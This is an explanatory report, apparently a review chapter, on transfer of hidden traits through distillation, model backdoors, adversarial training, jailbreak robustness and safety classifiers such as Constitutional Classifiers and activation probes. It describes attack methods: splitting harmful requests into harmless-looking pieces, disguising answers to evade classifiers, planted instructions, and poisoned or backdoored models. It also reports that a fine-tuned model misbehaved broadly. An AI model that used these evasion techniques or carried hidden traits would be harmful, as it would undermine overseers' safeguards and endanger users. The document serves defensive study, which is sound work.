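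Now suppose the student comes from a different base, whose output on the number task is *a* − *b*. The same training raises *a* to 0.5 but lowers *b* to −0.5, so the student ends up further from the teacher's preference than it started.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of the first case. Let *t* be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and let the matrix *J* record how the base model's outputs on the training prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jt*. If training minimises the squared difference, one small step of size η changes the student's weights by

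*s* = η *J*ᵀ*Jt*, and therefore *s* · *t* = η‖*Jt*‖² ≥ 0.

The product is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training prompts are about. The argument works only if both models have the same *J*, and a different base model would have a different *J*.

In the experiments with numbers, the preference usually came from instructions rather than changed weights. Blank and colleagues found that such instructions act much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along this vector removed more than half of the behaviour. This also helps explain why a shared base matters, since unrelated models arrange their representations differently. One model's vector was much less useful for predicting another model's outputs, and sometimes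 made the predictions worse.

Using different base models does not fully prevent transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models and cites another team that achieved the same. Phantom transfer also works between different models, which some researchers attribute to traces of meaning left in the text. A developer who generates training data with a model from another family therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

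### How reliable is subliminal learning?

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same standing instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without them.

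Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that the smallest add-ons transferred the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. These figures are close to a worst case because they come from the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer in each setting.

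LoRA and similar restrictions strengthened the transfer here, although defenders might expect them to limit unwanted changes because they keep a model close to its original state. Most of these experiments used small models and harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues reported that harmful tendencies can transfer in the same way, but nobody has shown how often this happens in commercial training.

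Most proposed defences require the developer to know which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, tried to find an unknown one. They had a teacher generate several datasets for different tasks, fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model on each, and compared the changes in the weights. They reasoned that a hidden trait should change every copy's weights in much the same way, while the changes from learning each task should differ.

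They therefore look for a direction in which the average change in weights is large compared with how much the change varies across datasets. They estimate the trait's direction as proportional to *S*⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change and *S* is the matrix of its variation.

For example, suppose three datasets change the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 along the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's direction. The averages are 1 and 6, so a simple average would point mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and about 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill, so the result points mostly towards the trait.

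The developer can exaggerate the change in this direction to see what the trait is, then remove it. In tests with animal preferences, removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss of task performance. However, the method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret it. It also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, and it may miss a trait that some datasets convey much more strongly than others.

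### Why a developer might limit copying

Copying a model through its outputs can also put the original at risk, because an attacker can use the copy as a source model for attacks on the original. Wang and colleagues describe such copies as a standard way to attack a private system. Angell and colleagues' experiment with copied answers suggests that attacks are more likely to transfer when the copy is closer to the original.

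In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use.

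Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms, but it did not publish the underlying records. Fortune (2026) reported the charges as allegations and asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models. It objects to competitors using false accounts, breaching its terms and regional restrictions, and acquiring abilities cheaply.

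Anthropic warns that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that copying undermines US export controls. This security argument is also different from the one about transfer. Anthropic reported no tests of whether attacks prepared on the three companies' models work better on Claude. The number of exchanges doesn't settle this, because it doesn't measure how closely any of those models came to resemble Claude.

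Anthropic's response includes running detectors for suspicious patterns of use, checking some accounts more strictly, sharing information with other companies, and working to make outputs less useful for training. These measures best suit large campaigns, which send many similar requests from coordinated accounts. Someone who wants a substitute for one narrow task may need far fewer requests. Papernot and colleagues used only 800 queries to imitate simple commercial classifiers, though a useful copy of a chatbot would probably take many more. Strict limits could also hinder researchers who legitimately send a model thousands of similar questions.

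### What each check can establish

A firm that downloads a model first needs to know that it has the right file. The publisher can hash the file and sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since someone with the private key signed it. The model could still contain a backdoor, because a publisher who unknowingly trained it on poisoned data would sign it anyway.

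Microsoft explains that an attacker can hide malware in a model file so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Formats such as safetensors prevent this by storing the weights as plain numbers without any program code, and ordinary malware scanners can check files in other formats. Neither measure helps against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor also consists of numbers. The separate code that runs the model also needs checking.

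Some tests can show whether one model was derived from another. The simplest compare the models' weights. Others compare their internal representations, which changed little when Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a model. An owner can also plant a fingerprint, a secret input that should produce a particular answer in any model derived from the original. This is technically a harmless backdoor, and Microsoft says its scanner may miss fingerprints of this kind.

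If the test finds a parent model, the firm knows which existing flaws to check for. If it doesn't, the model may still have inherited flaws, because fine-tuning can erase a fingerprint and a distilled model has its own weights.

A list of components covers more of the model's history. It should name the base model, any add-ons or merged models, the datasets, and any teacher model whose outputs went into training, with the version of each. It should also name the teacher's base model, since hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base. Like a record of data sources, the list helps trace flaws discovered later. But its accuracy and completeness depend on the information suppliers provide, and it can't include a poisoned dataset that nobody knew about.

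Scanning examines the model itself, but a clean result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor of the kind Microsoft tested. If the scanner catches 88% of these and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.12%. For kinds of backdoor that the scanner can't detect, a clean result doesn't change the estimate. A trigger that reliably sets off harmful behaviour is strong evidence of a problem, regardless of who put it there.

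A firm should repeat its safety tests after every fine-tune or merge, because the earlier tests were run on a different model. Training on even a narrow task can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The tests should include attacks that worked on the parent model. Comparing the two models' results would show whether the firm's own training had repaired the inherited weaknesses or added new ones.

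Research on subliminal learning suggests two ways to make these tests more thorough. Nief and colleagues' results are a reason to test the model with the standing instructions it had in training as well as those it will have in use. Feng and colleagues recommend open-ended tasks as well as direct questions. Many of their student models gave their own name, "Qwen", when asked for a favourite animal, but still mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers. Even thorough tests will miss a backdoor if no input contains its trigger.

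## How far can training make a model resist attacks built elsewhere?

Once tests have shown which attacks work on a model, its developer can train the model to resist them. Adversarial training does this by adding attacks to the training data along with the right answers. The developer can only train on attacks it already has or can make, but an outsider may use one built on a different model.

### Attacker and developer in one formula

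Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a contest between two sides:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, θ stands for the model's weights and *L* is the loss. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from a set *S* of allowed changes, such as all those that alter each pixel by no more than a small amount. In the inner part, "max over δ", the attacker picks the change that raises the loss most for the current weights. E averages this worst-case loss over all images. In the outer part, "min over θ", the developer looks for the weights that minimize this average.

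In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the most damaging changes to a batch of images. The developer adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and the algorithm then searches again with the new weights.

We can illustrate one round with a classifier that has two weights. It measures two features of a picture, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. A positive score means "cat". For a picture of a cat, the loss is 1 minus the score, or zero if the score is above 1. With weights (0.1, 0.2) and features (3, 0.5), a cat picture scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the classifier is right and the loss is 0.6.

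Now suppose the attacker can change each feature by up to 2. Both weights are positive, so the worst change lowers both features by 2, to (1, −1.5). The score falls to −0.2, the loss rises to 1.2 and the classifier no longer labels the picture a cat. To reduce this loss, training adds a fraction of the altered features to the weights. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are (0.2, 0.05). The same altered picture now scores 0.125, so the classifier labels it a cat again.

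Ordinary training would have used the unaltered features and reached weights of (0.4, 0.25). The attacked picture would then have scored only 0.025. The adversarial step does better under attack because it makes the classifier depend less on the second feature, which the attacker can reverse. But it does worse on the unaltered picture, which scores 0.625 instead of 1.325.

Real networks show the same trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training lowered the accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' networks from 95.2% to 87.3% on unaltered images. Against an attacker with full access to it, the trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly.

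Transferred attacks did less damage, though the difference depended on the source model. Attacks built on an ordinarily trained copy of the network left its accuracy at 85.6% or more, almost as high as with no attack. Attacks built on a copy that had also gone through adversarial training lowered it to 64.2%. A developer who tested only with ordinary public models would therefore have thought the network nearly immune.

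### Borrowing attacks from other models

Searching for the worst change at every training step takes a lot of computation, so researchers working with ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, used a quick attack that takes a single step along the gradient. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that the model learned to make this attack weak instead of learning to resist attacks in general. Near each image, the model's gradient no longer pointed in a direction useful to an attacker, an effect called gradient masking.

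Transferred attacks exposed the problem. The quick attack made one such model misclassify 26.6% of images when built with full access to that model, and 36.3% when built on a different, undefended network. Direct attacks usually do more damage than transferred ones.

Their solution, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training attacks from other models whose weights stay fixed, so the model in training can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradient. The researchers tested it with 20 attacks built on networks not used in training. The worst of them caused an error rate of 44.4% in an undefended network, 34.5% after standard adversarial training and 27.0% after the ensemble version. The error rate on unaltered images rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%.

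However, the method somewhat reduced protection against direct attacks, and slightly stronger ones still broke the model. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers a future transferred attack only if that attack is not much stronger, on average, than those used in training.

### Models that fail in different places

Another approach is to average the answers of several models. Such an ensemble helps little if one attack fools every member, so researchers tried to give the members different weaknesses.

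*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on the idea that models share fragile features. Its method imperceptibly alters a photograph of a dog, for example, until one member of an ensemble processes it internally as if it were a cat. It then trains the other members to classify the altered picture as a dog, which teaches them not to rely on the fragile features that misled the first. The method repeats this for each member. In an ensemble of three networks, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for an earlier method. Each member still had its own weaknesses, which an attacker with full access to the ensemble could exploit.

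*TRS* (2021) asked what two models need in order to share few weaknesses. It might seem enough for their gradients to point in different directions, but the paper proves that smoothness matters too. For a small attack of size ε that aims at a particular wrong label, it gives this limit on the chance of transfer:

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ − ε*B*(1 + √((1 + *s*)/2)) − βε² ).

The two ξ terms are the models' average losses on ordinary images. ℓ is the lowest loss that either model has for the attacker's label on an ordinary image, so it is high when neither model comes close to predicting that label. *B* is the greatest length of either model's gradient, and *s* is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients. β measures how quickly a gradient can change between nearby images, and is small for a smooth model.

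Suppose that ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.2, ℓ = 3, ε*B* = 1 and βε² = 0.1. If the gradients are identical somewhere (*s* = 1), at most 22% of attacks transfer. If they are never closer than a right angle (*s* = 0), the limit falls to 17%. But if the models are also less smooth, so that βε² is 0.8, the limit rises to 41%, which is worse than the 22% for smoother models with *s* = 1.

The experiments support this. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 ensemble only to have different gradients, an attack with full access reduced its accuracy to zero. Training for smoothness as well kept accuracy at 50.5% against the same attack, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE.

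### PubDef

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* specifically to defend against transferred attacks. They assume that the attacker can study any public model for the same task but cannot train a new one or send the target many queries. They leave other attacks to measures such as secret weights, query limits and monitoring.

The defence can be described as a game in which the attacker picks a public model and an attack method, and the defender picks a model to answer with. The defender's score is that model's accuracy. Suppose one of the defender's models is right 90% of the time against attack A and 50% against attack B, and another is right 50% of the time against A and 90% against B. If the defender always uses the same model, the attacker can choose the attack that reduces its accuracy to 50%. If the defender picks between the two at random each time, with equal probability,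 accuracy averages 70% against either attack.

When Sitawarin's team played this game with four attacks and four models, each trained against one of the attacks, the best random strategy scored 73.0%. A single model trained against all four attacks scored at least 90.4% against each, and the team used this approach for PubDef.

The main choice is then which public models supply the training attacks. The researchers used one model from each of up to four groups: ordinary models, two kinds of adversarially trained models, and models trained to cope with blurred or noisy pictures. They tested the trained model against 264 attacks, one for each pairing of 24 public models with 11 attack methods, and reported its accuracy under whichever attack worked best.

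| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst transferred attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% | not tested | not tested |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | not tested | not tested |
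| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. The others lowered its accuracy by a further 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet, which suggests that many transferred attacks are more alike than they seem.

PubDef's protection depends heavily on the attacker's access and resources. An attacker with full access to the weights reduced its accuracy to zero, and one who could send 1,000 queries reduced it to 8.8%. Adding random noise to every input raised accuracy under the query attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. The researchers also warn that a well-funded attacker could train a private stand-in, perhaps by using the target to label the data.

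### From pixels to language

These results all come from image classifiers, and the methods do not carry over easily to chatbots. The formula needs a set *S* of possible attacks. For images, researchers can define *S* as every change below a certain size, but nobody can list all the ways to rephrase a harmful request. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, compare the situation to whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers then find new ones.

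Refusal training, the basic form of safety training for language models, rewards a model for declining harmful requests. Adversarial training adds jailbreaks to the training examples. A newer approach targets the model's internal representations rather than the wording of requests. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reason that different jailbreaks lead to the same kind of harmful answer, so the internal activity behind that answer should be similar whichever jailbreak is used.

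Their training minimises

*c*₁ × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*′)) + *c*₂ × ‖*r* − *r*′‖.

Here *h* is the original model's representation of a harmful answer, and *h*′ is the new model's representation of the same text. The first term pushes *h*′ away from *h* until the two are at right angles, which makes the harmful answer incoherent as the model generates it. The two models' representations of harmless conversations are *r* and *r*′, and the second term keeps them close so that the new model stays useful. During training, the weight *c*₁ shrinks and *c*₂ grows.

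Zou and colleagues compared the three kinds of training on versions of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model.

| Measure | Refusal training | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of a gradient-based attack | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Success of jailbreaks transferred from another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Average success of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |
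| Score for general conversation, out of 10 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 |

The adversarially trained version did well against the gradient-based attack used in its training, but it resisted transferred jailbreaks hardly better than a model with refusal training alone. The comparison is imperfect because the adversarially trained version had also gone through less post-training of other kinds. Still, it suggests that a low success rate for one attack is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks built elsewhere.

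Circuit breakers worked much better against the transferred jailbreaks. On Llama 3 8B, which was harder to jailbreak even without them, they reduced the success rate of these attacks from 17.4% to 2.1%. However, the attacks were mostly existing methods, not ones designed to get around circuit breakers.

### Does thinking longer help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives developers another place to intervene. Deliberative alignment, a method from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, teaches a model its developer's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. The model doesn't have to recognise a particular jailbreak if it can work out that the request breaks a rule. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning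 Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) proposes training a model to decide whether a request is safe before it begins to reason.

Zaremba and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested whether more reasoning helps models resist attacks without any extra training. In one test, o1-preview and o1-mini had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, which an attacker filled with text meant to make them answer 42. On tasks like this, where the rule was clear, attacks often succeeded less as the models reasoned longer, and in many cases their success rate approached zero. Results were mixed on requests for harmful help. Attackers could look for a wording that made it unclear whether an answer would break the rules, and more reasoning time did not resolve that ambiguity.

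Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found much the same in 12 open-weight models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from about 35%. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned.

Longer reasoning can also do harm if the attacker can read it. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that at least one will is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In one model that Wu and colleagues tested, the share of cases in which the planted instruction appeared in the reasoning rose from about 10% to over 80% as the reasoning got longer. This may not matter if the final answer is still correct, but it does if the reasoning reveals a password or contains the harmful help the attacker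 wanted.

Extra reasoning did little against images built to attack another model. Images that researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard also fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested. McDonald, Lei and colleagues suggest in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) that a model can only apply its rules to an input it has understood, and that altered images disrupt that understanding.

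The researchers tested the idea by telling three vision-language models to ignore any text in a picture, then attacking them with full access. The attack still succeeded on the model with no adversarial training. In the model with the most adversarial training, the instruction made the attack harder: the loss that the attacker was trying to minimize rose from 12.4 to 21.1. Longer reasoning did little to make a larger reasoning model more robust until the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images. Reasoning time therefore seems to add to the robustness from training more than it replaces it.

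### Are bigger models safer?

Size alone has been an unreliable defence. Howe and colleagues found in 2024 that larger language models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not consistently. In the same year, Ren and colleagues found that models with more pretraining did worse on jailbreak tests. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that larger reasoning models could be easier to derail with a short irrelevant thought inserted into their reasoning.

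*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computing an attacker needs. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models it tested (0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters), the computing needed rose by a factor of 19.8 for a gradient-based attack, but only by a factor of 2.7 for a collection of hand-designed jailbreaks. These jailbreaks exploit how a model follows instructions, and a larger model may follow a clever instruction just as readily.

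Later training can also undo earlier gains. In the Tulu 3 family of models, the version with only supervised fine-tuning was harder to break than the versions that had gone on to preference training and reinforcement learning. Two attack methods could not reach a 50% success rate against it within their computing budget. This is another reason to repeat attack tests after every round of training.

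### The objection from adaptive attacks

Many of the results so far come from attacks built against another model or chosen without the defence in mind. Critics argue that only adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, can show whether it works. In a 2024 talk that Zaremba's team quotes, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said of his own field that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

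Gradient masking can make a model look more robust than it is. The ImageNet model misclassified 26.6% of images under the quick attack, but 64.8% after Tramèr and colleagues made a small change to the attack to get around the masking. In October 2025, researchers from several AI laboratories reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested, although the originally reported attack success rates for many of those defences were near zero.

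Average accuracy can hide the same weakness. In a 2017 competition, the winning defence classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some of the attacks. An attacker needs only one attack that works and will probably find it if given a few tries.

Some researchers now test defences against adaptive attackers. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a defence that works on a model's internal activity. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each combination of model and defence, and they report that their defence reduced the success of these attacks too. This is stronger evidence than a test on a fixed list of attacks can give, although a skilled person may still find an attack that the attacking models missed.

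### When a higher cost is enough

Defenders can answer that a safeguard can be useful without being perfect. Most people who misuse a chatbot will try jailbreaks they found online, and only a few can develop their own. If a model resists transferred attacks, the rest have to learn new skills, pay for help or give up.

Some evidence supports this reply. The attacking models in the activation-consistency study did not readily transfer to leading models, so an attacker might have to retrain one to use it elsewhere. *Risk Under Pressure* found that attacks transferred from a stand-in model soon reached a ceiling, which depended on the quality of the attack and the robustness of the target. Using more computing power on the same attack did not raise that ceiling. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaking times also show that safeguards can slow experts down considerably.

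But if an attack needed little compute to begin with, it can still need little after a large increase. On the figures in *Risk Under Pressure*, the 19.8-fold increase brought the compute required to 482 trillion operations, which one modern AI chip can perform in seconds.

Each attacker also has to bear the cost separately. If one person spends $10,000 on an attack and publishes it, and 1,000 others use it, the average cost is $10. The developer can then train against the attack or block it, but this works much better for a hosted model with an alert operator than for a downloaded one that nobody can recall. An attacker with an open-weight model also has the full access that defeated PubDef, and can remove the safety training altogether.

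How much protection comes from making attacks more expensive also depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants to send millions of fraudulent messages needs a cheap attack that keeps working, so a tenfold rise in cost may ruin the business. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need to succeed only once and may be willing to spend a great deal, so a higher cost gives the defender time but little assurance that the attack will fail.

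### Turning transfer to the defender's advantage

A developer can use transfer as an attacker does, by collecting attacks that worked on other models and trying them on its own model. Ensemble adversarial training and PubDef go further by training the model on them. This can also take less computing than standard adversarial training, because the developer can prepare the attacks once and reuse them. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that each pass through the training data with PubDef takes about a fifth of the computing of a standard pass. Preparing the attacks adds the equivalent of about 16 standard passes, so a full run of 50 passes with PubDef takes about as much computing as 26 standard ones.

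Variety matters more than quantity in such a collection. When Sitawarin's team left out one of the four groups of source models, PubDef's accuracy under attack fell by as much as 31.7 points. Raising the number of source models from four to as many as 24 added only about one point. The Mistral results suggest the same for language models, since training against one kind of attack left the model open to jailbreaks of other kinds. Attacks that have broken well-defended models are especially useful, because they transferred most widely in the agent contest.

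A developer also has to keep some attacks, and preferably some source models, out of training. Otherwise a good test result may only mean that the model has memorised the attacks used in training. Tramèr's team tested with attacks from networks they had not used in training.

Training against attacks can also affect a model's other protections. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) examined about 700 combinations of machine-learning defences, including adversarial training, data cleaning and watermarks that prove ownership. Some defences weakened others, and the result depended on the stage at which a developer applied each one and on their order within a stage. A developer who adds adversarial training should therefore also retest the existing defences.

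## What do safety classifiers around a deployed model add?

Adversarial training is meant to make the model itself refuse, while a safety classifier reads the exchange between a user and the model and can stop it. Someone who develops a jailbreak on an open-weight model knows only that it gets past that model's refusals. On a hosted model with a classifier, the same text also has to get past the classifier, and the attacker had no copy of it to practise on.

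### From written rules to a threshold

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its safeguards, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers after their "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. One example in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* is that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

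A language model uses the rules to write synthetic conversations, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid. The developers then fine-tune another language model, usually a small one, to tell the two kinds apart. Real conversations about making weapons are rare, so synthetic ones are much easier to get. If the developers change a rule, they can generate new examples to match.

The finished classifier gives each exchange a score, and the system blocks any exchange that scores above a threshold. Suppose three harmful exchanges score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and three harmless ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 blocks nothing harmless but misses two of the harmful exchanges. A threshold of 0.4 blocks all three harmful exchanges, but also the harmless one that scored 0.6. No threshold separates all the harmful exchanges from the harmless ones, so the developer has to decide which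 kind of mistake is worse.

Almost all real traffic is harmless, so even a low false positive rate affects many people. On a service with 10 million harmless exchanges a day, a rate of 0.38% means 38,000 wrongly blocked exchanges, and a rate of 0.05% means 5,000.

The trade-off also makes classifiers hard to compare, because lowering the threshold makes any classifier catch more attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets each classifier's threshold to block 0.1% of a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

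### The first system and its blind spot

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the first Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. One classifier read the user's prompt, and another read the model's answer as it appeared. Together they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find, still discovered one universal jailbreak. The system also used 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

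In later tests, Cunningham's team found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless. Others made the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that the answer made sense only when read with the prompt.

Such disguises make the model's answers less accurate, because it has to do two difficult things at once. Without any attack, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Under two attacks of this kind, its score fell to 49% and 32.3%, while guessing would get about 25%. This drop is the jailbreak tax that earlier researchers described. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

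### Reading the answer next to the question

They first replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt alone, then evaluates each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may look harmful when read with the prompt.

This took no special training, because the team's ordinary input classifiers also worked well on whole exchanges. But the safeguard needed about 50% more computing, because a larger model now read the answers instead of the smaller one used in the old design.

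### A cheap first stage

To bring the cost down, the team put two classifiers in sequence, an arrangement called a cascade. A small one reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running the two stages on one exchange, and *r* is the share that the first passes on, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *r* × *c*₂.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Together they therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything, and the small classifier accounted for about 77% of that.

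Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. Only part of this saving came from the cascade, because the newer, more efficient second-stage classifier would have cut compute to a third by itself.

The first stage can raise many false alarms with little harm because a flagged exchange only goes to the second stage for another check. Misses matter more because the second stage never checks exchanges that the first lets through. If the first stage flags 99% of attacks and the second blocks 95% of those, the cascade stops 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94% of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collection.

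OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, in which a small classifier first checks whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject, such as biology. If it is, a classifier that uses more compute judges the conversation. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead.

### Detectors inside the model

Even a small external classifier has to reprocess the whole conversation, although the protected model's internal activity already contains much of the information the classifier needs. In their suffix study, Ball and colleagues suggested monitoring that activity for signs of an attack. Cunningham's team built such detectors, called linear activation probes, but theirs look for harmful content rather than a weakened tendency to refuse.

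At each token *t*, a probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p*ₜ = σ(*W* · ψₜ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here ψₜ is the list of internal numbers, or activations, that the model has computed at that token. *W* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds *b*. The function σ turns this total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *W* and *b* but doesn't change the model.

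For instance, with three activations (2, −1, 0.5), weights (1, 0.5, 2) and *b* = −1.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1.5 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. A real probe uses far more activations. The team's best probe used activations from every layer of the model, and probes limited to fewer layers let more attacks through.

A probe that judged every token separately would raise too many false alarms, because one odd word could stop a harmless answer. During training, the researchers averaged the totals over 16 consecutive tokens. If 15 tokens each have a total of −3 and one has a total of 8, the last token alone would give a probability above 0.999. The average over all 16 is about −2.3, which gives a probability of 0.09. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

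The labels cause another difficulty. Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful conversation may begin innocently. Imagine two conversations with the same opening, only one of which later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers instead gave each position in the conversation a weight in the training loss:

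*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ/τ).

Here *z*ₜ is the averaged total at position *t*, the sum runs over all positions *s* in the conversation, and τ controls how unequal the weights are. With τ = 1 and totals of −3, −3 and 2, the weights are about 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The probe therefore learns almost entirely from the position with the highest total, so a harmless opening to a harmful conversation has little effect. In a harmless conversation, a mistakenly high total gets nearly all the weight, which is appropriate because one false alarm is enough to interrupt an answer. Probes trained with both changes let fewer attacks through than probes trained with only one.

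Probes take little compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

The team tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. This resembles a transfer test because the red-teamers had not designed their attacks to beat this probe. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence of how well the probe would stop an attacker who adapts to it. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than either external classifier, although the researchers had matched the false positive rates of all three on general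 conversation. An average false positive rate doesn't show whether one group of users gets most of the refusals.

### Combining the probe with a classifier

The final system uses the probe as its first stage. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier).

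Averaging helps most when the two detectors make different mistakes. On the earlier attacks, the probe's ranking of exchanges by suspicion agreed less with the Haiku classifier's ranking than another external classifier's did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and it cost less to run. The researchers chose the best weights using the same attacks they reported results on, which slightly overstates the combination's performance, but equal weights did almost as well.

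Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are also much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. But the suffixes that Ball and colleagues studied worked largely by shifting these representations.

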